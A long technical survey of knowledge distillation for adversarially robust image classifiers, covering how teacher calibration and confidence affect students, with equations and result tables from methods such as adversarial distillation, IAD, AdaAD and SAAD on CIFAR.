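$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tilde L - L)^2\bigr] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\Bigl[\sum_k T_k(x)\,\ell_k(x)\Bigr] \;+\; C\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert T(x) - p(\cdot|x)\rVert_2\Bigr)^2$$

for some constant $C$. More images shrink the first term but not the second, which depends on how far the teacher is from the posterior. The proof assumes that the loss is bounded and that the teacher and student learn from separate samples. It gives only an upper limit, which may be loose.

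An inaccurate teacher can still be better than labels when data are scarce. Suppose 70% of blurry pictures show cats, but an overconfident teacher outputs 0.9 for "cat" on every one. Its squared error is $(0.9 - 0.7)^2 = 0.04$. A single label, read as a probability of 1 or 0, has an expected squared error of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. Averaging $n$ labels reduces this to $0.21/n$, so the labels need at least six pictures to give a better estimate than the teacher.

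Menon and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-100 by training ResNets with 8 to 56 layers and distilling each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their log loss and calibration error rose, and the 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student. Depth also changes how similar the teacher is to the student, so calibration may not fully explain the result.

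Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, look at individual training steps instead. If the targets are the exact posteriors and the student has learned them, the gradient of the loss (output minus target for each logit) is zero for every image. With plain labels it is zero only on average, so each step keeps pushing the weights $\theta$ around the optimum $\theta^*$. Their bound after $s$ steps of size $\alpha$ is

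$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_s - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1-\alpha\mu)^s\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta^*\rVert^2 + \frac{2\alpha}{\mu}\,\sigma^2$$

Here $\mu$ describes the curvature of the loss, and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared gradient at the optimum. With exact posteriors, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the last term disappears. An imperfect teacher helps if its $\sigma^2$ is smaller than that of plain labels. This part of the theory assumes that the teacher's errors average out to zero. Errors from overconfidence don't average out, because they consistently bias the top class's probability upward.

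Morad and colleagues then compared ordinary teachers with Bayesian ones, which average the outputs of many sets of weights and tend to be better calibrated. Across 12 pairs of teacher and student on CIFAR-100, Bayesian teachers raised the students' accuracy by up to 4.27 points. In the pair with the largest gain, the Bayesian teacher was only 0.26 points more accurate than the ordinary one. Another kind of Bayesian teacher, which takes less compute because it is made from an already trained network, was always slightly less accurate than that network but produced better students in 11 of the 12 pairs. These results are hard to explain by the teachers' accuracy alone.

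Researchers disagree somewhat about what the student gains. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that distillation makes training more efficient but doesn't lead to a better final model. In the generalised linear models they analyse, a student trained on a teacher's probabilities converges to the same solution as one trained on labels, but with less random variation. This advantage grows with the variance of the labels. If this carries over to images, soft labels should matter little for clear photographs and more for attacked ones, where the original image's class is less certain.

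In their review *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn that a poorly calibrated teacher pulls the student towards wrong targets, and that teachers can become less reliable on shifted inputs. Goldblum and colleagues suspected something similar about attacked images, though this matters only if the teacher has to classify them.

### Distillation on natural images

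Defensive distillation, proposed in 2016, trained a student at a raised temperature on the outputs of a naturally trained teacher with the same architecture. The student withstood one type of attack, but Carlini and Wagner then broke the defense with several attacks, because the method had mostly hidden the gradients that attackers use.

Goldblum and colleagues first confirmed that students of a naturally trained teacher have no robustness, then switched to adversarially trained teachers. Some of these were trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network for giving different outputs on a natural image and its attacked version. Most of the students were MobileNetV2s, small networks designed for phones. A MobileNetV2 has 2.3 million parameters, while the ResNet-18 has 11.2 million and the Wide ResNet has 46.2 million. The students were trained only on natural images.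 In the table, robust accuracy means accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Teacher | Teacher, robust | Student | Student, natural | Student, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, natural | 0.0% | ResNet-18 | 94.92% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, natural | 0.0% | MobileNetV2 | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13% | 40.13% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
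| Wide ResNet, adversarial | 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.60% | 21.69% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial (CIFAR-100) | 28.36% | MobileNetV2 | 25.54% | 1.30% |

Students of the robust ResNet-18 kept most of its robustness without training on attacked images. The Wide ResNets were at least as robust, but their students kept much less of that robustness, so a stronger teacher can produce a less robust student. The student that reached 92.49% accuracy on natural images outperformed its teacher, which reached 84.41%. It had evidently learned to classify natural images in a different, less robust way.

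On CIFAR-100, the student barely learned the task. Giving plain labels 5% of the weight in the loss raised its natural accuracy to 75.94%, but its robust accuracy fell to 0.02%. On CIFAR-10, giving them even 1% of the weight reduced the robust accuracy of the MobileNetV2 student distilled from the ResNet-18 from 38.21% to 28.36%.

The temperature made little difference. Robust accuracy was 38.2% to 38.7% at temperatures from 10 to 100, and 35.4% at a temperature of 1. This comparison doesn't test whether calibrated targets help, because the student used the same temperature as the teacher and so inherits any overconfidence whatever the temperature.

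### What outputs on natural images can convey

The example with two features shows how robustness can pass to a student through natural inputs alone. The robust classifier has log-odds of $2x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, the feature that an attack can reverse. Because natural inputs vary in both features, a student that matches this teacher on all of them must also learn $2x_1$, so it has the same 84.1% accuracy under attack. A student of the natural classifier learns $4x_1 + 16x_2$ and is right 24.0% of the time under the full attack.

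For images, the teacher's outputs can similarly show which patterns it ignores. A robust teacher gives similar probabilities to two photographs that differ mainly in non-robust features, and a student has to do the same to match it. A robust teacher also has much smaller gaps between its logits, which may keep the student's logits from becoming too steep.

This works only to the extent that the natural images cover the relevant variation. In the example they cover all of it, but real photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, so a student can match its teacher on the photographs and still behave differently elsewhere. Training the student on more variations of the photographs should therefore help. In Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, random flips and crops raised the student's robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%.

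None of this requires the teacher to be calibrated under attack. Multiplying the robust classifier's log-odds by ten, to $20x_1$, doesn't change its predictions, so a student that matches it is still right 84.1% of the time under attack. But their mean confidence on attacked inputs is now about 0.98 instead of 0.84. We therefore can't infer from a student's robust accuracy whether its teacher was calibrated on those inputs.

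### Adversarial distillation

Since ordinary distillation often failed to pass on robustness, Goldblum and colleagues added attacked images to the student's training. Their loss is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(S^t(x+\delta),\,T^t(x)\bigr) + (1-\alpha)\,L\bigl(S^t(x),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The superscript $t$ marks outputs at temperature $t$, $L$ is the cross-entropy, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the teacher's soft labels. A 10-step PGD attack computes the change $\delta$ to raise the student's cross-entropy on the inherited label. Given the attacked image, the student has to reproduce the teacher's output on the natural one. In most experiments $\alpha$ is 1, so the inherited label is used only to craft the attack.

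The table compares ways of training a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| Ordinary distillation, robust ResNet-18 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Adversarial distillation, natural Wide ResNet | 84.43% | 42.51% |
| Adversarial distillation, natural ResNet-18 | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| Adversarial distillation, robust ResNet-18 | 79.47% | 50.22% |
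| Adversarial distillation, TRADES Wide ResNet | 82.63% | 50.42% |

The method also worked on CIFAR-100, where the student reached 27.64% robust accuracy, close to its teacher's 28.36%. Adversarial training without a teacher gave 22.80%.

The natural ResNet-18 misclassifies every image that PGD crafts against it, but adversarial distillation from it still produces a student with 44.61% robust accuracy. Most of the student's robustness must therefore come from training on attacked images. Using the robust ResNet-18 as the teacher instead raises the student's robust accuracy by 5.6 points and lowers its natural accuracy by 4.7 points.

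Students can also become more robust than their teachers. The robust ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 44.46%, but a new ResNet-18 distilled from it reached 51.21%. The gain seems to come from combining soft labels with fresh attacks on the student, since the student can't have copied it from the teacher.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested other attacks, including DeepFool and 1,000-step PGD, and adversarial distillation kept its advantage over adversarial training. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) later used AutoAttack. Under this attack, a ResNet-18 student reached 45.83% accuracy after adversarial training with inherited labels, and 49.19% with Goldblum and colleagues' method and a TRADES Wide ResNet as teacher. But it reached 49.23% with TRADES and no separate teacher. TRADES uses the network's own output on the natural image as the target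 for the attacked one, so the network acts as its own teacher. A separate teacher therefore gave no advantage for this student, and an advantage of 1.2 points for a MobileNetV2.

### The natural image or the attacked image as the teacher's input

The loss compares $S(x')$, where $x' = x + \delta$ is the attacked image, with $T(x)$, so the results above don't depend on the teacher's output on the attacked image, $T(x')$.

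At temperature 1, the student's best output for a given $x'$ is the average of $T(x)$ over all the natural images that the attack moves to $x'$. If each natural image has only one possible label and the teacher assigns that label probability 1, this average equals the correct probability under the adversarial distribution. In principle, a student can therefore learn well-calibrated probabilities for attacked images from a teacher that is accurate only on natural ones.

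But a training set rarely contains many images that the attack moves to the same place, so the error of each target matters too. In the two-feature example, suppose an attack on the robust classifier produces an input with $x_1 = 1$. Before the attack, $x_1$ was either 2, with label +1, or 0, with label −1. Given $x_1$ alone, the label is +1 with probability 0.88, so a student that ignores $x_2$ should output 0.88. The table compares possible targets for this student, using a typical value of $x_2$ for each label.

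| Target for "+1" | Label +1 (88%) | Label −1 (12%) | Average | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited label | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| Natural teacher, $T(x)$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| Natural teacher, $T(x')$ | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.101 |
| Robust teacher, $T(x)$ | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.026 |
| Robust teacher, $T(x')$ | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |

The natural teacher's outputs are almost the same as the labels, so the student gains almost nothing from them. The robust teacher's outputs on natural inputs are slightly too high on average, but they vary much less, and their expected squared error is a quarter of the natural teacher's. This is the trade-off between bias and variance that Menon and colleagues describe. It can make a robust teacher better even if the student never sees its outputs on attacked inputs.

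In this idealised case, the robust teacher's $T(x')$ would be the perfect target, in line with the conjecture. Goldblum and colleagues found that, on images, replacing $T(x)$ with $T(x')$ in their loss lowered both natural and robust accuracy, though they give no figures. They also added images attacked against the teacher to ordinary distillation, with the teacher's outputs on those images as targets. Robust accuracy was 38.33%, compared with 38.21% without these images.

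These two results are evidence against using $T(x')$ as the target in practice, but they don't show that a robust teacher is poorly calibrated on adversarial images. A calibrated teacher can still often be wrong. Suppose it outputs 0.7 for "cat" on a photograph and, after an attack, 0.4 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog". Over many such images, the probabilities after the attack may match how often each label is correct, but a student that copies them learns to call this attacked cat a dog, while a student trained on $T(x)$ learns to keep the original answer.

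Another method, IAD, uses $T(x')$ only to decide how far to trust the teacher. If the teacher gives the inherited label a low probability on the attacked image, the student relies more on its own output on the natural image. Fang and colleagues recommend this kind of adjustment when a teacher's reliability varies between inputs. The adjustment made almost no difference in Zi and colleagues' comparison, where a ResNet-18 reached 49.10% accuracy under AutoAttack with IAD and 49.19% with Goldblum and colleagues' method.

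A direct test of the conjecture would have to change the teacher's calibration on attacked images and nothing else:

1. Take a natural and a robust teacher, and craft attacked images against the student.
2. Measure the log loss and calibration error of both teachers on held-out images of this kind.
3. Train students with $T(x')$ as the target, once with each teacher's original outputs and once after rescaling its logits to improve calibration without changing the predicted classes. Only the teacher's logits should be rescaled, since otherwise the student can undo the change.
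4. Compare the students' accuracy and calibration under an attack that played no part in training.

If the conjecture is right, better-calibrated outputs should produce better students, and recalibrating the natural teacher should close part of the gap between it and the robust teacher. Temperature scaling may not be enough for the natural teacher if it is often more confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

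Dong and colleagues covered part of this test in their work on label noise. They took their targets from a robust network's outputs on attacked images, and fitting those targets to held-out attacked images improved robust accuracy, mainly at the end of training. But the fit changed two settings at once, and they didn't compare against a naturally trained teacher.

### Natural, smoothed and robust soft labels

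The closest published test of the two kinds of teacher is by Zi and colleagues. They changed the adversarial distillation loss so that it contains no inherited labels at all:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(S(x),\,T(x)\bigr) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(S(x'),\,T(x)\bigr)$$

The attack on the student also changes to maximise the divergence between $S(x')$ and $T(x)$. The temperature is 1, so the targets are the teacher's actual probabilities. The same ResNet-18 was trained with this loss on three kinds of soft label. The first came from label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all classes. The other two came from a naturally trained Wide ResNet and an adversarially trained one.

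| Soft labels | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| Label smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Robust teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

Robust soft labels are clearly best, and the natural teacher's are worse than labels smoothed by a fixed rule. The teachers' outputs here are all for natural images, where a natural network is usually more accurate than a robust one, so the natural teacher's poor calibration under attack is not enough to explain why its labels are worse.

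Confidence on the training images is a more likely reason. Zi and colleagues found that the natural teacher's probabilities were more concentrated on the correct class than the robust teacher's. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Why distillation helps*, explain label smoothing as accepting some bias in return for lower variance. If smoothing turns the labels for the blurry picture into 0.9 and 0.1, the average target for "cat" falls from 0.70 to 0.66, but the expected squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.136.

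Lower confidence seems to account for a good part of the robust teacher's advantage. Replacing natural soft labels with smoothed ones, which contain no information about the image beyond its label, closes 5.0 of the 8.6 points between the two teachers. The other 3.6 points must come from something else, such as information about which classes look alike or which images are ambiguous. At the end of training, smoothing closes only 1.8 of the 9.2 points, so it does much less than the robust teacher to prevent robust overfitting.

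Zi and colleagues conclude that non-robust soft labels, including smoothed ones, can't improve robustness. Their results don't quite support this for label smoothing, because ordinary adversarial training of the same network reached 45.83%, two points below training with smoothed labels. This comparison is rough, because the two runs also differ in attack and training length. For the same reason, it isn't clear why the natural teacher's soft labels did three points worse than inherited labels, which they should closely resemble.

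Measuring directly how much robust information the labels contain would require a robust teacher and a natural teacher that are equally confident on the training images. Zi and colleagues didn't match their teachers' confidence, so their experiment shows that the choice of teacher matters but doesn't show which property of the teacher's probabilities is responsible.

### Naturally trained teachers that help

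Other researchers have used natural teachers on purpose. Boundary-guided training, for example, trains a natural and a robust network together, and pulls the robust network's outputs on attacked images towards the natural network's outputs on the originals. This is meant to give the robust network the natural network's more accurate class boundaries.

Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, investigated why natural teachers had helped in some studies and hurt in others. They ran five methods with a natural teacher, using students of two sizes on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on natural images and under PGD for three of the five methods.

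| Method | Wide ResNet, natural | Wide ResNet, PGD | ResNet-18, natural | ResNet-18, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 86.84% | 56.83% | 83.92% | 51.71% |
| Goldblum and colleagues' loss | 88.84% | 58.22% | 80.11% | 48.60% |
| Zi and colleagues' loss | 87.91% | 60.46% | 86.93% | 46.00% |
| Boundary-guided training | 88.70% | 59.64% | 77.85% | 45.80% |

All five methods raised the Wide ResNet's robust accuracy and lowered the ResNet-18's. A natural teacher is therefore not harmful in itself, and Zi and colleagues' result for a ResNet-18 may not hold for larger students. Zhou and Pei think the natural teacher's outputs are good targets but too hard for a small network to learn.

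They explain the benefit with a simplified model in which each class has two features. Suppose we can recognise cats by their ears or their tail, and 60% of pictures show both, 20% only the ears and 20% only the tail. A network that has learned only the ears gets 80% of the pictures right. In natural training, also learning the tail can only help. In adversarial training, a newly learned feature is easy to attack at first, so it can cause more errors on the pictures that show both features than it prevents on those that show only the tail. The network may then never learn it. A naturally trained teacher has learned both features, and its outputs can guide the student towards the second one.

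This would explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on natural images, but the theory is about idealised data, and its result depends on how vulnerable the new feature is. The table doesn't test the theory directly.

Zhou and Pei's own method made a natural teacher useful for the smaller network too. The student starts from the weights of a naturally trained network and then minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(T^\tau(x),\,S(x')\bigr) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(S(x),\,S(x')\bigr)$$

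where $\tau$ is a temperature for the teacher only, and the second term keeps the student's outputs on the natural and attacked images similar. With $\beta = 6$, the student reached 83.45% on natural images and 51.87% under AutoAttack. This is about as robust as Zi and colleagues' student of a robust teacher, although the two studies used different training settings.

Softening the natural teacher's outputs raised the student's accuracy under PGD from 53.40% at a temperature of 1 to 56.81% at a temperature of 5. The temperature applied only to the teacher. Zheng and Yang (2024) explain in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* that this makes the student learn the softer probabilities themselves, whereas if both networks use the temperature, the student's normal outputs can stay as sharp as the teacher's. They see the temperature as a way to bring the teacher's outputs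 closer to the true posterior, which they distinguish from making the teacher more accurate.

Most of the method's improvement over ordinary adversarial training doesn't depend on the natural teacher's soft labels, however. Without them, accuracy under PGD fell from 56.80% to 55.34%, still above the 51.71% of ordinary adversarial training, and natural accuracy fell from 83.45% to 82.20%. Starting from random weights instead of naturally trained ones had a similar effect.

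Distillation can also combine a natural and a robust teacher. Fang and colleagues describe the general form, in which the target is a weighted average of several teachers' probabilities and the weights can vary from image to image. A natural teacher could then have more influence on natural images and a robust one on attacked images. Robust overfitting fell when Dong and colleagues added a natural teacher to their robust soft labels, but they also averaged the student's weights in the same experiment, so the natural teacher's share of the improvement is unknown.

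## When a robust teacher's probabilities do not suit the student

An adversarially trained teacher has learned to withstand attacks on itself. In adversarial distillation, the attacks target the student instead, and they change as the student learns. The teacher's robust accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well the teacher classifies the student's adversarial images, or how good its probabilities are as targets.

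### Teachers that get the student's images wrong

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, measured a robust teacher's accuracy on images attacked against its student and found that it fell during training. They think the attacks become harder as the student becomes more robust, and the teacher has never seen such images. They distinguish three cases:

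- If the teacher is right about both the natural and the attacked image, the student should trust it.
- If the teacher is right only about the natural image, the student should trust it partly and also use its own output.
- If the teacher is wrong about the natural image, the student should rely on itself.

They rule out a fourth case, where the teacher is wrong about the natural image but right about the attacked one, reasoning that an attack only makes a prediction worse. That is true of the network under attack, but here the attack targets the student, so the teacher's prediction could occasionally improve.

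Their method, IAD, replaces the three cases with a continuous weight $\alpha$, which is the teacher's probability for the inherited label $y$ on the attacked image, raised to a power. In its simpler version, the student's loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(S(x'),\,T(x)\bigr) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(S(x'),\,S(x)\bigr), \qquad \alpha = T_y(x')^{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the usual setting, $\alpha$ falls slowly as the teacher's probability for the correct class falls, from 0.93 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.63 at 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the student also trains for 60 epochs with $\alpha$ fixed at 1, because its own outputs are unreliable at first.

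The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 students whose teachers are also ResNet-18s.

| Dataset and teacher | Teacher | Goldblum and colleagues' loss | IAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 46.70% | 48.05% | 48.66% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 49.47% | 49.92% | 50.17% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 21.55% | 23.34% | 23.66% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 23.46% | 25.36% | 25.84% |

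The gains over the older loss are consistent but small, at 0.3 to 0.6 points. They may come from the second term, which keeps the student's outputs on the two images similar, as TRADES does. They don't seem to come from relying less on the teacher. The teacher's term in the loss always has a weight of 1, and when Zhu and colleagues multiplied it by $\alpha$, accuracy under PGD fell from 52.14% to 51.77%. Accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 48.3% and 48.7% for values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1.

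### Asking the teacher about the attacked image

IAD's main target is still the teacher's output on the natural image. AdaAD, a method from 2023, uses the teacher's output on the attacked image instead. It also changes the attack, which now looks for the image on which the student and teacher disagree most:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(S(x'),\,T(x')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

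*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) compared AdaAD with five other methods, using 15 robust teachers from RobustBench and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. With every teacher, AdaAD produced a more robust student than Goldblum and colleagues' loss did, by 3.9 points on average under AutoAttack. It also beat Zi and colleagues' loss with every teacher, by 1.5 points on average.

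This result supports the original conjecture more than Goldblum and colleagues' own trial did, in which outputs on attacked images were worse targets than outputs on natural ones. The two results needn't conflict, because AdaAD changes the attack as well as the target. They show that a robust teacher's probabilities on attacked images can be useful.

AdaAD is slow and uses a lot of memory because each step of the attack needs gradients from the teacher as well as the student. In Lee and Chung's tests, it completed 1.2 epochs an hour, compared with 17.8 for Goldblum and colleagues' loss, and used almost six times as much memory as that loss. IGDM, a 2025 addition to AdaAD, also trains the student to match how the teacher's output changes when the image changes. With most teachers, it made the student slightly more robust than AdaAD alone did.

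PeerAiD (2024) instead changes the teacher to a peer network, which trains alongside the student on images crafted to attack the student. This directly addresses the mismatch between the two sets of attacks. However, a peer that sees the same training images many times could become very confident about them, which is a separate problem.

### Stronger teachers can produce weaker students

Zi and colleagues distilled a ResNet-18 student from six teachers of increasing size. The student's robustness rose with teacher size up to a Wide ResNet-34-10 (34 layers, ten times the usual width), about 4.5 times the student's size, then fell with larger teachers. The researchers called this robust saturation and suggested that the largest teachers were too complex for the student to learn from.

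However, the teachers differed in more than size. Zi and colleagues trained the four smaller ones with TRADES but took the two largest from another research group. The student's robustness began to fall at the same point where the training method changed.

The 15 teachers in Lee and Chung's comparison provide a better test, because several have the same architecture. TRADES without a separate teacher gave a robust accuracy of 46.5%. Averaged over the six distillation methods, students of the four Wide ResNet-28-10 teachers had robust accuracies from 41.8% to 48.5%, depending on the teacher. Students of a ResNet-18 teacher, which is no larger than the student, reached only 45.4%. Size alone therefore does not explain why some teachers fail.

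Lee and Chung call a teacher effective if its students beat TRADES by more than three points on average, and ineffective if its students fall more than three points short. Three teachers were effective, three ineffective and nine in between. The table shows four of the 15 by their RobustBench names, with students trained using Zi and colleagues' loss.

| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student's late drop, PGD | Transferable images |
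|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 | 98.1% |
| Rebuffi, Wide ResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 | 67.7% |
| Bartoldson, Wide ResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 | 19.9% |
| Gowal, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 | 14.9% |

Bartoldson, the most robust of the 15 teachers, is among the ineffective ones. Its student also shows robust overfitting, losing 5.44 points between its best epoch and the end of training.

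The last column gives the share of training images on which the student's attack transfers to the teacher. Let $x_S$ be the image attacked against the student and $x_T$ the same image attacked against the teacher. The attack counts as transferable if the teacher's output on $x_S$ is at least as close to its output on $x_T$ as to its output on the natural image:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(T(x),\,T(x_S)\bigr) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(T(x_T),\,T(x_S)\bigr)$$

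An attack can be transferable because it makes the teacher less certain, even if the teacher still classifies the image correctly. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 on the natural image, 0.5 under its own attack and 0.7 under the student's, with "dog" as the only alternative. The divergence of the teacher's output under the student's attack is 0.32 from its output on the natural image and 0.08 from its output under its own attack. The student's attack is therefore transferable, although the teacher still predicts "cat".

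### Right, but too confident for the student

Ineffective teachers classify nearly all of the student's adversarial images correctly. When Lee and Chung used the training images to attack trained students, the Bartoldson teacher classified 98.7% of the resulting images correctly, and the Gowal teacher 99.4%. Correcting the few mistakes didn't help the student. When they swapped the probabilities of the true and predicted classes wherever a teacher was wrong, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack went from 50.35% to 50.07%.

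This is almost the opposite of the problem Zhu and colleagues described. A likely reason is that their ResNet-18 teachers were about as robust as the students, whereas the later teachers are much stronger.

On the student's attacked images, the ineffective teachers' outputs have low entropy, with nearly all the probability on one class. Effective teachers are more uncertain, even though they can also classify these images correctly.

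To see how this affects the student, Lee and Chung measured how much students differ when they learn from different data. They trained two students on separate halves of CIFAR-10 and attacked both on the same test images. With $\hat q$ for one student's output under attack, and $\bar q$ for the students' geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, the adversarial variance is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\hat q,\,\bar q)\bigr]$$

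It was 0.006 for students of Chen and 0.027 for students of Rebuffi, but 0.083 for students of Bartoldson and 0.306 for students of Gowal. Students of a confident teacher therefore depend much more on which images they train on.

These teachers differ in many ways besides confidence, so the most informative test changes a single teacher's outputs. Lee and Chung took Rebuffi, an effective teacher, and mixed its probabilities with the inherited label. Increasing the label's share raised the variance, and higher variance went with greater robust overfitting. If Rebuffi was usually right, mixing made its targets both more confident and more accurate on the training images, yet the students got worse. But mixing also shrank the differences between the wrong classes' probabilities, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

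The share of transferable images is harder to interpret. It correlates with the student's robustness across the 15 teachers, but it also depends on the student, so it may partly be a result of successful distillation rather than a cause of it.

### Giving less weight to confident targets

Lee and Chung's method, SAAD, multiplies each image's loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image:

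$$w = -\sum_k T_k(x')\,\log T_k(x')$$

If the teacher gives one of ten classes a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly, the weight is 0.08. If that probability is 0.7, the weight is 1.27, about 16 times as much. Entropy is used in place of transferability, because measuring transferability would require a separate attack on the teacher for every image. It is an imperfect substitute, with an AUC of 0.77 for telling transferable images from others.

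With Gowal as the teacher, SAAD reached 50.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.76% for AdaAD with IGDM, the method it builds on. But SAAD also averages the student's weights late in training, which reduces overfitting by itself. With the same averaging, AdaAD with IGDM reached 48.18%, so SAAD's weighting of images accounts for about 2.2 of the 5.6 points. SAAD's natural accuracy was lower, at 83.69% versus 86.09%. A second version, which adds a loss on natural images wherever the teacher is confident, recovered the difference, with 86.39% natural and 49.72% robust accuracy.

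SAAD's gain almost disappears when the teacher is already suitable. With Chen's Wide ResNet-34-20, another effective teacher, SAAD reached 52.69% and AdaAD with IGDM reached 52.55%. Both are better than any result SAAD achieved with the Gowal or Bartoldson teacher, so choosing a suitable teacher helps more than reweighting the images when using an unsuitable one.

The weights work better if they come from attacked images. With Gowal as the teacher, basing them on the entropy of its outputs on natural images gave 47.85%, 2.5 points less than SAAD. A robust teacher's uncertainty under attack thus seems to carry information that its outputs on natural images lack, as the conjecture suggests. However, SAAD uses this uncertainty to choose weights as well as targets.

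### Images that a student cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for the training images responsible for the harm. They trained 60 networks of the same architecture, with ten random starts for each of six methods. They then attacked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with 10-step PGD, using each network from the epoch with its best robust test accuracy. An image is robustly unlearnable for that architecture if all 60 networks get it wrong under this attack, and learnable if all 60 get it right.

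| Architecture | Unlearnable | Learnable |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

For MobileNetV2, 18% of the training images are unlearnable, compared with 3% for the largest network. Most of these images can't be mislabelled, since larger networks classify them correctly. The number also falls when the attack is limited to smaller changes. For a ResNet-18, it drops from 5,217 images at the usual limit of 8/255 to 642 at 4/255 and 38 at 2/255.

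Lee and Chung conclude that small networks can't represent some of the robust features that large ones use. The counts alone don't prove this. They come from training images, so a large network may get some of them right because it has memorised them by its best epoch.

The evidence about the small network is better. A ResNet-18 eventually fits its unlearnable images too, because adversarial training continues past the best epoch. When Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of these images, the network still fitted nearly all of them, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of equally many learnable images did serious damage. The correct labels of the unlearnable images therefore did almost nothing to help this network on new images.

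Results on the test images also support this. The network classified about 10% of them correctly under attack at the best epoch but not at the end of training. Without an attack, the final network got over 95% of this group right, so it could still recognise the objects but had lost its resistance to small changes.

### Why confident targets force memorisation

Lee and Chung explain this with a simplified model that has two classes, +1 and −1, and two robust features, $u$ and $v$. Each image has several patches. One patch contains a signal, which is $u$ in learnable images and $v$ in unlearnable ones. The signal's sign matches the label. The other patches contain random noise that differs from image to image.

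The student is a two-layer network whose weights have no component along $v$, so it cannot detect that feature. Both possible teachers are robust and make confident predictions on learnable images. On unlearnable images, the confident teacher uses $v$ and gives the correct label a probability close to 1, while the uncertain teacher does not use $v$ and outputs 0.5.

Training then goes as follows:

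1. The student learns $u$ quickly with either teacher. Its outputs on learnable images come to match the targets, so these images stop changing the weights much.
2. On an unlearnable image, the student's probability for the correct label is still about 0.5. The gradient is the output minus the target, which is 0 with the uncertain teacher and about −0.5 with the confident one.
3. The confident teacher's target therefore keeps pushing the student to raise its output. The student can't use $v$, so it can do this only by adjusting its weights to the noise patches of that particular image.
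4. The student now treats this noise pattern as evidence for a class. The permitted change is larger than the typical noise value, so an attacker can add roughly the same pattern to a new image and outweigh the signal from $u$.

The fourth step explains why memorising a few images harms the student on others. Lee and Chung prove that, with the confident teacher, the student's error under attack on new learnable images is at least about one half. With the uncertain teacher, this error approaches zero, even over a training period long enough for memorisation under the confident teacher. Adversarial training with plain labels fails in the same way as training with the confident teacher, because the targets are practically the same.

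The model also explains why the overfitting comes late. With $a$ for the strength of the signal, $r$ for the typical length of a noise patch and $N$ for the number of training images, the times needed to memorise noise and to learn $u$ have a ratio of roughly

$$\frac{T_{\text{noise}}}{T_u} \approx N\Bigl(\frac{a}{r}\Bigr)^3$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The signal is the same in all learnable images, while each noise pattern occurs only once and contributes $1/N$ of the average gradient. If the signal and the noise are equally strong and there are 200 images, memorising takes about 200 times as long.

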